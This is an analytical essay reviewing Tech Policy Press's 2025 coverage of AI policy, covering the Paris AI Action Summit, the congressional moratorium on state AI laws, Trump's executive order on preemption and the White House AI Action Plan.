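# Tech Policy Press on AI in 2025: the Paris summit, state-law preemption, the US Action Plan and the EU's rules

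## What Tech Policy Press is, and how it covered the Paris AI Action Summit

Tech Policy Press is a US nonprofit publication on technology and democracy. Justin Hendrix, its chief executive and editor, founded it with Bryan Jones, who now chairs the board. It began as Protego Press, a nonprofit corporation in Texas. The two founders provided most of its initial funding, and other individuals made small donations. Its stated aim is to "advance a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy". Its listed concerns include concentrated corporate power, geopolitics, surveillance, discrimination and elections, but not existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

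Its grants in 2025 came from Reset.tech, the MacArthur, Knight and Ford foundations and the Omidyar Network. DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google, made a charitable donation. The editors say that donors have no part in editorial decisions, but that they occasionally publish people whose organisations share the publication's funders. These ties are relevant when an article criticises Google or asks for more money for civil society.

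Tech Policy Press published more than 1,100 posts in 2025, according to *Top 30 Most Read Pieces on Tech Policy Press in 2025* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025). Its small staff wrote some of them, fellows wrote others, and unpaid outside contributors wrote many. The editors chose nine of the fellows from over 800 applicants, according to Tech Policy Press' *2025 Fellowship Program*. The Tech Policy Press guidelines require outside contributors to disclose any affiliation or funding that bears on their subject, or might seem to. The guidelines also distinguish an Analysis, which uses evidence to explain a bill, a study or a policy debate, from a Perspective, which argues for what should or should not happen. Opinions are the author's alone, not those of the publication, its board or its masthead. For example, an article that roughly welcomed the end of AI safety did not represent the publication's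 position. Unpaid contributors usually have a salaried job elsewhere, and those who covered the Paris summit often worked for a university, a think tank or a campaign group.

Five disputes over AI policy recur in the 2025 coverage. The first concerned the Paris AI Action Summit, held on 10 and 11 February. The second was about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Congress fought over a moratorium on state AI laws from May to July, and the wider dispute returned late in the year. The third concerned the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July. The other two concerned the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law whose requirements depend on a system's risk and take effect in stages. A voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models appeared in July, and on 19 November the European Commission proposed amending the Act in a package known as the Digital Omnibus.

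### Before the summit

The Paris summit was the third in a series. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in the UK in November 2023, 28 countries including the United States and China called for cooperation on the risks of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models at the time. A smaller meeting followed in Seoul in May 2024. France hosted the third and dropped the word "safety" from the name.

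*From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025), published on 5 February, discussed the change. Hugo Neuillé, a specialist in technology and international security, quoted Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy on AI, who thought that talk of safety dwells on risk and so tends to "prevent people from being on the front foot". The organisers also wanted to show that they were not just "meeting to meet". The programme still covered safety under "Trust in AI", one of five themes alongside public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance.

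Neuillé read the new name as part of a French balancing act. France wanted American chips and investors for Mistral, its leading AI company. It had also invited India to co-chair the summit, and in 2024 had issued a joint declaration with China that covered existential risk. It had tried to loosen the AI Act to help Mistral before voting for the act, and a week before the summit it announced a national safety institute. Neuillé saw gains in this strategy but feared that it would weaken what the earlier summits had achieved, and doubted that Washington and Beijing would again agree on shared principles. They did not, as China signed the final statement and the United States refused to.

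A week earlier, on 28 January, the publication had run a different complaint, *The Paris AI Action Summit*, written for the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly. Max von Thun and Michelle Nie predicted that the summit would fail in its aim of serving the public interest unless it confronted the largest technology companies' hold on AI. As evidence, they noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have two-thirds of the cloud computing market, on which model training depends, and that Nvidia and TSMC dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips. The same companies, they added, advise governments on AI strategy and sat in the working groups for the EU's Code of Practice.

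Von Thun and Nie went furthest when they counted OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Mistral as labs under Big Tech's "actual or de facto control". Google owns DeepMind, but the other three are separate companies tied to larger ones by investment and cloud contracts, and how far such ties amount to control is open to dispute. Neuillé, for example, presented Mistral as France's route to independence. The summit's signatories addressed concentration briefly in the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which mentions "avoiding market concentration" within a priority about helping innovation. The actions listed beneath it include a platform for public interest AI and new observatories for energy and jobs, but no competition measures.

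### Rival speeches and similar aims

Mark Scott, a contributing editor, reported from the summit for Tech Policy Press on 11 February and found that Washington and Brussels shared goals despite their rival speeches. US Vice President JD Vance promised continued American leadership in AI. Macron promised to simplify European rules and "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced €50 billion of public money, on top of €150 billion that companies had pledged. Scott concluded that competition had displaced safety as the guiding aim on both sides of the Atlantic. He made much the same case that day for DFRLab, a research group on digital policy, in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025).

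Vance heard a rebuttal the night before his speech, at an Élysée Palace dinner addressed by Alondra Nelson, who once ran the White House science office and sat on the summit's steering committee. Nelson (2025), in *Three Fallacies*, which Tech Policy Press printed in full on 14 February, rejected the idea that a society must trade safety against progress. Nelson cited environmental standards, which drove the development of catalytic converters, and aviation rules, which made aircraft safer. Both are fair examples of rules that made engineers invent something, but they don't establish which AI rules would do the same and which would only add cost.

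*Paths Diverge at the Paris AI Action Summit* (Hendrix, 2025), a podcast of 16 February, combines speeches from Paris with others from a conference in Washington held on the summit's second day. Vance attacked the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and its data protection law, GDPR, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its companies. Von der Leyen defended the AI Act as one set of rules in place of 27 national ones, then promised to cut red tape. Hendrix thought the gulf between Europe and the United States had widened, but that nations in general were moving towards exploiting AI and away from restricting it.

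The disagreement with Scott is smaller than it looks. The speeches support Hendrix on who may regulate American companies, but they support Scott on economic aims, and the Digital Omnibus nine months later was the kind of simplification Macron and von der Leyen had promised.

The Washington half of the podcast has aged better than the Paris half because it previews the next dispute, over state AI laws. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favours new technologies, said state legislators had already introduced well over 300 AI bills in their current sessions. Chilson accepted narrow laws against sexual deepfakes. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, wanted broader laws because companies were using AI to decide who got a job, a loan or a home, often without telling the people affected. With Congress idle, Jain thought states such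 as Colorado were right to step in. Olivia Zhu, a former Biden official, sympathised with the states but feared a patchwork of 50 frameworks, each needing technical staff that state governments mostly lack. Against Nelson's examples, Zhu cited earlier work in the industry, where some engineers had spent nearly all their time on GDPR compliance.

Hendrix let most of the clips run without comment, but he should have corrected one. In it, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, told the conference that the EU was creating "a nearly universal licensing requirement" for all but the lowest-risk uses of AI. The AI Act has no such requirement. It leaves most systems free of heavy duties and lets many developers of high-risk ones assess their own compliance. Without a correction, a listener new to the subject would have misunderstood the law at the centre of the dispute.

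### Who signed

Tech Policy Press also gave inconsistent figures for the number of signatories. Introducing Nelson's speech on 14 February, Hendrix wrote that 60 nations had agreed to the final statement. Two days later, the figure on the podcast was "more than 70 other nations". The larger figure probably comes from the French presidency's release of 11 February, which has 73 numbered entries. One of these repeats Estonia and 15 are institutions, among them UNESCO, the AI company Hugging Face, the university Sciences Po and Jain's own Center for Democracy & Technology, which leaves 57 countries. The list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) adds Cambodia and drops most of the institutions, leaving 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The correct number of signatories is therefore 60, and neither list includes 70 countries.

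China's signature on the statement surprised observers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against excessive AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). For the first time, the United States and the United Kingdom each declined to sign a statement from one of these summits.

### The view from the margins

Between 20 and 26 February, Tech Policy Press published a series of essays from a symposium on public participation in AI, held in Paris just before the summit. Their shared complaint was that governments and companies had talked about the public interest without including the public. In *The Participatory Turn*, Davies and Tennison (2025), who helped organise the symposium, contrast its volunteer staff and budget of less than $5,000 with the lavish company receptions held that week. Thousands of people had contributed to an online consultation before the summit, yet such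 efforts "remained firmly on the margin".

The essayists disagreed on what to do about it. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, wanted civil society to have more say in AI governance. They saw AI governance as a social dilemma in which each state fears losing investment if it regulates alone, so all of them regulate too little. Involving civil society might shift that equilibrium, they argued, if it had secure funding and allies among regulators. They cited the American and British refusals to sign as evidence of the problem. Both authors work with Sciences Po, and they did not mention that it was on the French list of signatories.

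*AI Countergovernance* (Attard-Frost, Brandusescu and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and industry have co-opted phrases such as "public interest AI", and that communities do better to organise against bad policy than to work with them on it. Its example is Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a 2022 bill that unions, researchers and advocacy groups fought through open letters, briefs and testimony. The bill died in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended the session. The campaign deserves some of the credit because it had helped to stall the bill in committee, but Canada got neither the improved bill nor the replacement that campaigners had wanted.

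This argument applied to Current AI, a $400 million fund launched at the summit to support AI in the public interest. In *Participatory AI*, Davies, Colom and colleagues (2025) asked how the public would influence the fund, and warned that consulting people badly is worse than leaving them out. They judged a consultation by whether it could change a particular model, regulation or deployment, and by how much of the decision its organisers had handed over.

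### MacCarthy's case against existential risk

The most combative article, *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (MacCarthy, 2025), came on 24 February from Mark MacCarthy, an adjunct professor at Georgetown University. Its title answered a complaint by Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, that Paris had "guillotined" the work begun at Bletchley. Most reporters had described the summit as a victory of innovation over regulation, but MacCarthy thought its lasting result was a chance to marginalise existential risk "once and for all".

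The argument starts in March 2023, when Tegmark's institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their largest experiments. In May, hundreds of prominent people signed a sentence that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. On MacCarthy's account, policymakers found these fears embarrassing but did not dare dismiss them, so they used the term "AI safety", which was loose enough to cover ordinary security problems and still satisfy people worried about extinction. But the term remained associated with runaway machines, and the summits at Bletchley and Seoul gave that idea official standing.

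MacCarthy welcomed the break because he thought the speculative fears had distracted governments from dangers that needed work now. He listed three that arise in the model itself: help for non-experts who want to make chemical or biological weapons, disinformation across text, images and video, and new kinds of cyberattack. He added algorithmic bias, which he wanted developers to deal with in the model instead of leaving it to the businesses that use the model. He was not arguing for deregulation, and he praised the British and American AI safety institutes for testing OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. He also approved when the UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, because the new name fitted its work. He wondered whether the American institute would survive the Trump administration. It did, but the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI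 Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

MacCarthy called existential risk "far-fetched" and "science-fiction" but gave no reason to think it unlikely, though the rest of his argument depends on that claim. His advice on the final statement also fits poorly with his own priorities. He thought the United States and Britain had missed an opportunity by not signing, because their signatures would have cemented the demotion of existential risk. But of his three model-level dangers, the statement covers only disinformation, in a promise to address risks to "information integrity", and leaves out weapons and cyberattacks. The British government gave nearly that reason for refusing, saying that the text did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. Britain therefore had a decent case for not signing, judging by MacCarthy's own list of real risks.

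### The opposite verdict

Writers who take existential risk seriously were appalled by the same events. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that had leaked a draft of the summit's statement, published *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. According to the article, the organisers pushed an international scientific report on AI safety, produced through the Bletchley process, into a side event while company executives took the main stage. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected human-level AI by 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, called the summit a missed opportunity.

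The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher still in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, where he judged the statement worse than nothing. He thought Britain was right to reject it for saying too little about security, but that the Americans had refused for the wrong reason. He wrote that they had pressed for the removal of the safety language and then objected to what remained, such as the references to inclusion.

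The signatories commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there, though they added nothing to them. Both critics therefore overstated their case, Transformer in writing that Paris had ignored the promises made in Seoul "entirely", and Mowshowitz in writing that the draft had nothing on previous commitments. The critics and MacCarthy agree that the summit moved existential risk off the agenda, so that main fact is fairly secure. They disagree about whether the risk is real, and the summit produced no evidence on that.

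Tech Policy Press gave this side little coverage. Neuillé came closest to presenting it, hoping that the AI safety community would remain "a steady guiding force". MacCarthy gave Russell and Tegmark a sentence each, presenting them as the losers.

### Once and for all?

MacCarthy's forecast held for about nineteen months. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged, as the Center for AI Safety reported that month in its newsletter *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, while judging current models low-risk. The center is not a neutral observer, since it published the one-sentence 2023 statement that MacCarthy complained about. But extinction risk is no longer a marginal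 subject when a senior researcher at a leading lab estimates it to be that high.

Public attention doesn't prove that the fear is sound, and MacCarthy could still be right that it distracts from nearer dangers. But the expectation that one summit could end discussion of the subject for good was wrong. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Peter Wildeford had warned at the time against overreacting to a change of mood, which he expected to shift again. Mowshowitz's post was despairing, but he also thought the course could change quickly once more capable systems forced people to confront the question.

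## The failed ban on state AI laws and the renewed push to override them

Three months after the Washington panel on state AI laws, House Republicans tried to stop states from enforcing them. On 11 May 2025 Brett Guthrie, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released budget text that would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". The committee approved this moratorium three days later.

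In *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, Hendrix (2025) traced the idea to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In May 2024 Thierer had proposed a "learning period" without burdensome new AI rules, citing the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, borrowed the phrase at a hearing in early May 2025 and asked four technology executives whether they would support a ten-year learning period. Sam Altman of OpenAI wasn't sure what the term meant, but said a single light-touch federal approach "sounds great to me".

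Hendrix also quoted Cruz's claim that the 1998 law had imposed a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes. Congress set it at three years, as Goodman pointed out two weeks later in a Tech Policy Press article, *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional* (2025). Cruz's claim made the House proposal look more conventional than it was.

Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority under a process called reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 votes. But the Byrd rule lets senators strike anything "extraneous" to the budget from such a bill. The committee therefore paired the moratorium with $500 million for AI tools in federal computer systems, and supporters argued that conflicting state laws would make those tools harder to buy. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May (Hendrix and Lima-Strong,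 *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*, 2025). By then members had added an exemption for laws that carry a criminal penalty. Cristiano Lima-Strong, an editor at Tech Policy Press, said in the podcast *Will a Moratorium on State AI Laws Advance in the US Senate?* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025) that this might encourage states to turn more AI harms into crimes.

It was hard to tell which laws the ban covered. The text exempted "generally applicable" laws that treat AI like other technology, and Neil Chilson thought it was easy to test for this by asking whether a law singled out AI. His comment was one of eight in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025), where only he and Thierer supported the ban. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) pointed out that the exemption had three conditions joined by "and",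 so a law had to meet all of them. One was that the law remove obstacles to AI or use AI to speed up tasks such as licensing. Few privacy or civil rights laws do either, so on a literal reading the ban could cover them. Chilson was probably right about what the drafters intended, but judges would have started from the wording, and the House had revised the text without changing the "and".

Lima-Strong (2025), in *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium*, reported how Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that opposed the ban, sorted state AI laws by their risk of being blocked. The group thought the ban would probably block Colorado's AI Act, which requires developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. It also expected the ban to block Utah's disclosure rules for generative AI and two Illinois laws on AI in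 hiring. It thought Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists from deepfakes, was at some risk, and that rules for a state's own use of AI were fairly safe. Lima-Strong disclosed that the group had received money from the Omidyar Network, but not that Omidyar also funds Tech Policy Press.

### The Senate version and the 99–1 vote

In June Cruz's committee changed the ban so that states that kept enforcing their AI laws would lose access to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for bringing internet service to rural and other poorly connected places. This made the ban look more like a budget measure, and on 21 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, accepted it under the Byrd rule. Hendrix (2025), in *Proposed Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws Clears Hurdle in US Senate*, called the path "procedurally clear". But within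 a week the parliamentarian had advised Cruz to rewrite the text, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank.

Senators also disagreed about how much money a state would lose by defying the ban. The ban's supporters said that only the $500 million the bill added to BEAD was at stake. Stephanie Weiner, a former chief counsel of the agency that runs the programme, doubted this in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (Weiner, 2025). She argued that the drafters could easily have limited the condition to the new money but had used broader wording, and that they required states to certify compliance in all their BEAD reports. In her view, the agency could take funds back from a state that failed to certify, and courts would give that state little help.

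Weiner's article appeared on 27 June, the day the Senate released a new draft. The Center for American Progress thought the draft fixed nearly every problem it had raised about the existing funds, so Weiner's reading was out of date almost at once. But Neenan (2025) reported for Broadband Breakfast that Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, still disagreed about the $42.45 billion on 30 June.

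Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had objected since May that the ban threatened the ELVIS Act. At the end of June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year version, with new wording meant to let states protect their residents from abuses of AI. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, saying that large technology companies could still "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate passed the amendment 99–1 early on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

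In *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, Hendrix (2025) described growing opposition to the moratorium from both parties, consumer groups, unions, civil rights groups, faith-based organisations and state officials. The opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*.

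The coalition was real but weaker than the margin suggests. After the deal failed, Cruz himself urged senators to remove the provision, so many of the 99 votes came from people who could support another attempt. Hendrix expected that Cruz might try again with a separate bill. Lima-Strong had said in the May podcast that supporters could attach a defeated ban to another must-pass bill, such as the defence package. House Republicans tried to do that in November.

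### Fifty sets of rules, or none

The main argument for the ban was that complying with fifty sets of state rules would be expensive. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank with some corporate funding, made this argument at length in *Fragmented AI Laws Will Slow Federal IT Modernization in the US* (Castro, 2025). An AI system costs a lot to build but little to supply to one more customer, so developers need a large market. If state rules shrink that market, the average cost per customer rises, and all customers, including federal agencies, pay more. Big companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so supporters presented the ban as a help to start-ups.

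Castro's economic argument is reasonable, but he did not name a state law that had raised the price of a federal purchase. He cited facial recognition as a technology that benefited from a unified market, which is an awkward example because Illinois has restricted companies' use of biometric data since 2008.

Supporters also pointed to more than 1,000 state AI bills. That number is a poor guide to cost because most bills never become law. Scott Babwah Brennen, a researcher who tracks state technology laws, told Lima-Strong he thought only a couple of dozen had passed that year (*How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate*, podcast, 13 July 2025). Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports argued in the May collection that most state laws covered narrow uses such as deepfakes or self-driving cars, so a developer might not have to worry about any of them. That description was fair in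 May but less so after California enacted SB 53, a law for developers of frontier models, in the autumn.

Competition with China gave supporters another argument. The Center for Data Innovation, which Castro directs, noted that China's 2025 rules on labelling AI-generated content apply uniformly to all providers, while American developers face a growing list of state rules. In IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce made a similar comparison with Europe, which he said "would never allow its member states" to regulate AI by themselves. But China and the EU wrote common rules, while the moratorium would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones, so both comparisons are better arguments for a national AI law than for the ban.

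Opponents focused on this gap. Rotenberg, Hickok and Randolph (2025), in *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Short-Sighted and Ill-Conceived*, quoted the 40 attorneys general, who warned that the bill offered no regulation to replace what states would lose. They preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, replied in committee that nobody wanted the pause to last ten years and that Congress should use it to write a national framework. Congress's record on privacy is not encouraging. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recalled on the July podcast that people in 2010 had confidently expected a federal privacy law, which Congress still had not passed fifteen years later.

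Thierer answered that the ban would leave consumers well protected because laws on fraud, civil rights and defective products already apply to AI. Gideon Lichfield, a former editor of WIRED, thought he was partly right. In *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium* (Lichfield, 2025), he argued that Illinois, for example, hardly needs a special law against racial discrimination by hiring software when discrimination in hiring is already illegal. But nobody can predict every use of AI, and some uses may cause harm that no existing law covers. Lichfield therefore proposed a moratorium only on rules for how companies develop AI, leaving states free to regulate how people use it. He compared rules on use to speed limits, which make driving safer without restricting what cars Ford can build.

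This is the best compromise that Tech Policy Press published, but Lichfield didn't work out what it would mean for safety. The bills he would have blocked included New York's RAISE Act, which required developers to have safety protocols and audits to prevent "critical harm" from their models. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, a rule against attacking power grids may come too late. Lichfield explained how such bills would burden developers, but not how rules on use could prevent the same harm.

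Goodman questioned whether Congress had the power to impose the ban. Ordinary preemption replaces state rules with federal ones or protects a federal scheme from interference, whereas the House proposal only barred states from acting. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from authorising sports betting, because Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. Goodman thought the moratorium was "almost certainly" unlawful. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation disagreed, arguing that a moratorium without federal standards would be a bad idea but within Congress's power. Goodman was therefore too certain, and no court had to settle the question because the Senate removed the provision.

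### The defence bill and the leaked draft

States kept legislating after the July vote. Brennen told Lima-Strong that they were "forging ahead" with rules for frontier models, though none had yet become law. He also saw the parties diverging. Bills against algorithmic discrimination had lost Republican support, and a Texas legislator had narrowed his own bill to cover mainly government use of AI. Tsukayama doubted that state legislators would accept another federal offer to "override all your laws and replace it with nothing". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan revived the idea of using federal funds to pressure states.

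On 17 November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republicans were considering adding a moratorium to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Lima-Strong (2025) pointed out in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* that a defence bill, unlike the summer's budget bill, needs 60 Senate votes, so Republicans would need Democratic support. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called the provision "a poison pill" and promised to block it. Some Republicans, including Josh Hawley of Missouri, also disliked it. By 2 December Scalise had conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

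The White House was already preparing another way to override state AI laws. Hendrix (2025), in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, summarised a six-page draft that proposed suing states and attaching conditions to their broadband money. He noted that the lawsuits resembled an idea from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. The firm's position was milder than the comparison suggests, since it accepts in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that states should regulate harmful local uses such as fraud and discrimination.

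In an article labeled News, Hendrix called the draft "as much a political screed as a policy document" and described the planned review of state laws as a "hit list". A reader who relied on the publication's labels would have expected such language in a Perspective.

### What the signed order could do

President Trump signed the order on 11 December. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, went through its instructions agency by agency:

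- The attorney general would set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The commerce secretary would list "onerous" state laws and tie BEAD money to a review of each state's AI rules. Other agencies would consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.
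- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make developers alter a model's "truthful outputs".
- The president's AI adviser, David Sacks, would help draft a law for Congress that preempts conflicting state laws.

Hendrix reported that the final version had gained a "carve-out" for state laws on child safety, some data centre rules and states' own use of AI. But the passage he quoted only restricts what the White House may propose to Congress, and does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. Sacks promised at the signing that the administration would leave such laws alone, but the order does not include that promise.

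None of these instructions cancels a state law. "The President cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop," Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology said of the draft. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump’s Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) likewise states that only Congress can preempt state laws. The president can tell federal officials to use their existing powers, and the dispute was over how far those powers go.

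In *Why Trump's AI EO Will be DOA in Court*, Olivier Sylvain (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, thought federal agencies' powers did not go far enough to override state AI laws. He relied on *Gonzales v. Oregon*, a case about a state law that let doctors prescribe lethal drugs to terminally ill patients. The Justice Department had declared that this was not a legitimate medical use of the drugs, but the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never clearly given the department power to decide that. Congress has passed no law on state AI regulation, so Sylvain expected the agencies to fail in the same way. He also thought the FTC's powers were a poor fit because they are aimed at scams and false claims, and most AI outputs can't be proved true or false in that sense.

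*Gonzales* is more relevant to the FTC and FCC provisions than to the task force. When the Justice Department sues a state, a judge decides whether the state law is valid, so the department does not need the power to override the law itself. The lawsuits therefore depend more on the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from unduly burdening interstate trade even where Congress has passed no law.

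Most of the lawyers who examined this theory thought it was weak. Jed Stiglitz of Cornell University told Axios that the doctrine mainly forbids states from favouring their own companies, and that it is hard to see this as the purpose of rules on safety or bias (*Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court*, 2025). *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, in the conservative Daily Signal, agreed, saying that state AI laws treat local and outside firms alike. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, thought the task force might still defeat some state laws, but probably not the ones the draft named.

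Sylvain conceded that a court had once struck down a New York law on indecent material online because it burdened other states. But he argued that companies can now detect where users are and tailor a service to each state. This works for a chatbot's age limits, but less well for rules on how a company develops and tests a model, since companies usually build one model for the whole country. Even so, in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's rules for pork sold in the state, even though they forced farmers elsewhere to change how they kept pigs.

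Axios noted that the order's funding conditions could conflict with Congress's constitutional control of federal spending, because they would withhold internet grants to influence a possibly unrelated AI policy. Sylvain mentioned the money only in passing because he thought the Justice Department and FTC provisions attacked the states most directly. But a state can lose money, or fear losing it, long before a court rules, so the order could affect states even if every legal objection to it was right.

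### Preemption in 2026

For some months the threat seemed to work. The Justice Department announced its task force in January 2026, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia dropped a broad bill on AI and children's safety under pressure from industry and the White House. Industry money added to the pressure. Leading the Future, a $100 million campaign group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had begun to target politicians who wanted to regulate AI, as Tech Brew reported in *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). AI safety advocates hoped to raise $50 million for rival groups.

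By September the mood had reversed. PYMNTS's *States Defy Washington, Tech Lobby as Voter Backlash Fuels AI Regulation*, which draws on reporting by Politico, describes state legislators working on frontier-model safety, independent audits, children's chatbots and data centres. Fiefia had defeated a state senator whom Leading the Future supported, and planned to bring his bill back. Sylvain was right that the order could not stop the states by itself, but his article barely warned that the order might intimidate them for a while.

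Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that month that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely, although it would still need Trump's signature. A ban that offers nothing in place of state laws has little chance in the new Congress, which takes office in January 2027, but preemption is more plausible as part of a federal law that sets its own AI rules. Lima-Strong noted in November 2025 that some Democrats as well as Republicans had insisted, in the long argument over data privacy, that a national standard should override state laws. They could make the same bargain on AI.

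## The Trump administration's AI Action Plan

The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate voted 99–1 to drop the moratorium. President Trump had ordered the plan in January, and the government received more than 10,000 public comments on it, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). Tech Policy Press published its main news report on the plan, Lima-Strong's *Unpacking Trump’s AI Action Plan* (2025), on the day of the release.

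The plan is a set of recommendations to federal agencies under three pillars: accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Most of the recommendations have no effect until an agency acts on them, but Trump signed three executive orders the day the plan was released to begin carrying out some of them. One told agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Another aimed to speed up permits for data centres and offered financial support to large projects, such as those needing more than 100 megawatts. The third created a programme to export "full-stack" packages of American chips, models and software to allies so that they would not depend on Chinese technology.

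Lima-Strong began with deregulation. The White House wanted a review of every Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation begun under President Biden, and of the agency's past orders and settlements, to find any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Lima-Strong thought this could greatly reduce scrutiny of technology companies' AI products. He also reported that the administration would open federal land to data centre developers and bypass rules under the National Environmental Policy Act and the Clean Water Act. Under the Clean Water Act, the White House asked agencies to explore a single nationwide permit for data centres and to streamline or reduce existing regulations.

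The White House wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to delete references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Lima-Strong found that the 2023 framework never explicitly mentions misinformation, disinformation or climate change. It does call for decisions "informed by a diverse team" and refers to AI's environmental impact, so NIST had only a little to delete. Supporters and critics still argued as if the framework were full of such language. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025), for example, called the deletions an important step toward restoring public trust in AI standards.

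### The "soft moratorium"

Lima-Strong used the term "soft moratorium" for the part of the plan that links federal funding to state AI rules. Under the plan, reproduced in full in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), agencies with "AI-related discretionary funding programs" (grants that officials have some freedom to award or refuse) should "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where a state's rules might make the money less effective. But the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation".

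Lima-Strong expected dozens, if not hundreds, of skirmishes between states and agencies. His label describes the plan's aim well, but its method was quite different from the moratorium's. Congress would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws, while the plan let them do so if they were willing to risk losing grants. LawAI said the White House had wisely rejected the moratorium's "maximalist position". The Foundation for American Innovation called the condition a reasonable incentive. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought it closely mirrored the failed moratorium, and noted that several large companies had complained about a patchwork of state laws in their comments on the plan.

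The White House had not defined words such as "burdensome", which determined how much the condition would cost a state. Matthew Sparks, writing for Georgetown Law, doubted that it would change much in California, which already has so much of the industry and its infrastructure. He suspected that the softer wording about "prudent laws" was meant to reassure Republican states, many of which had banned AI-generated sexual images. He also thought the vagueness could hurt technology companies, because they could not tell which state rules would survive.

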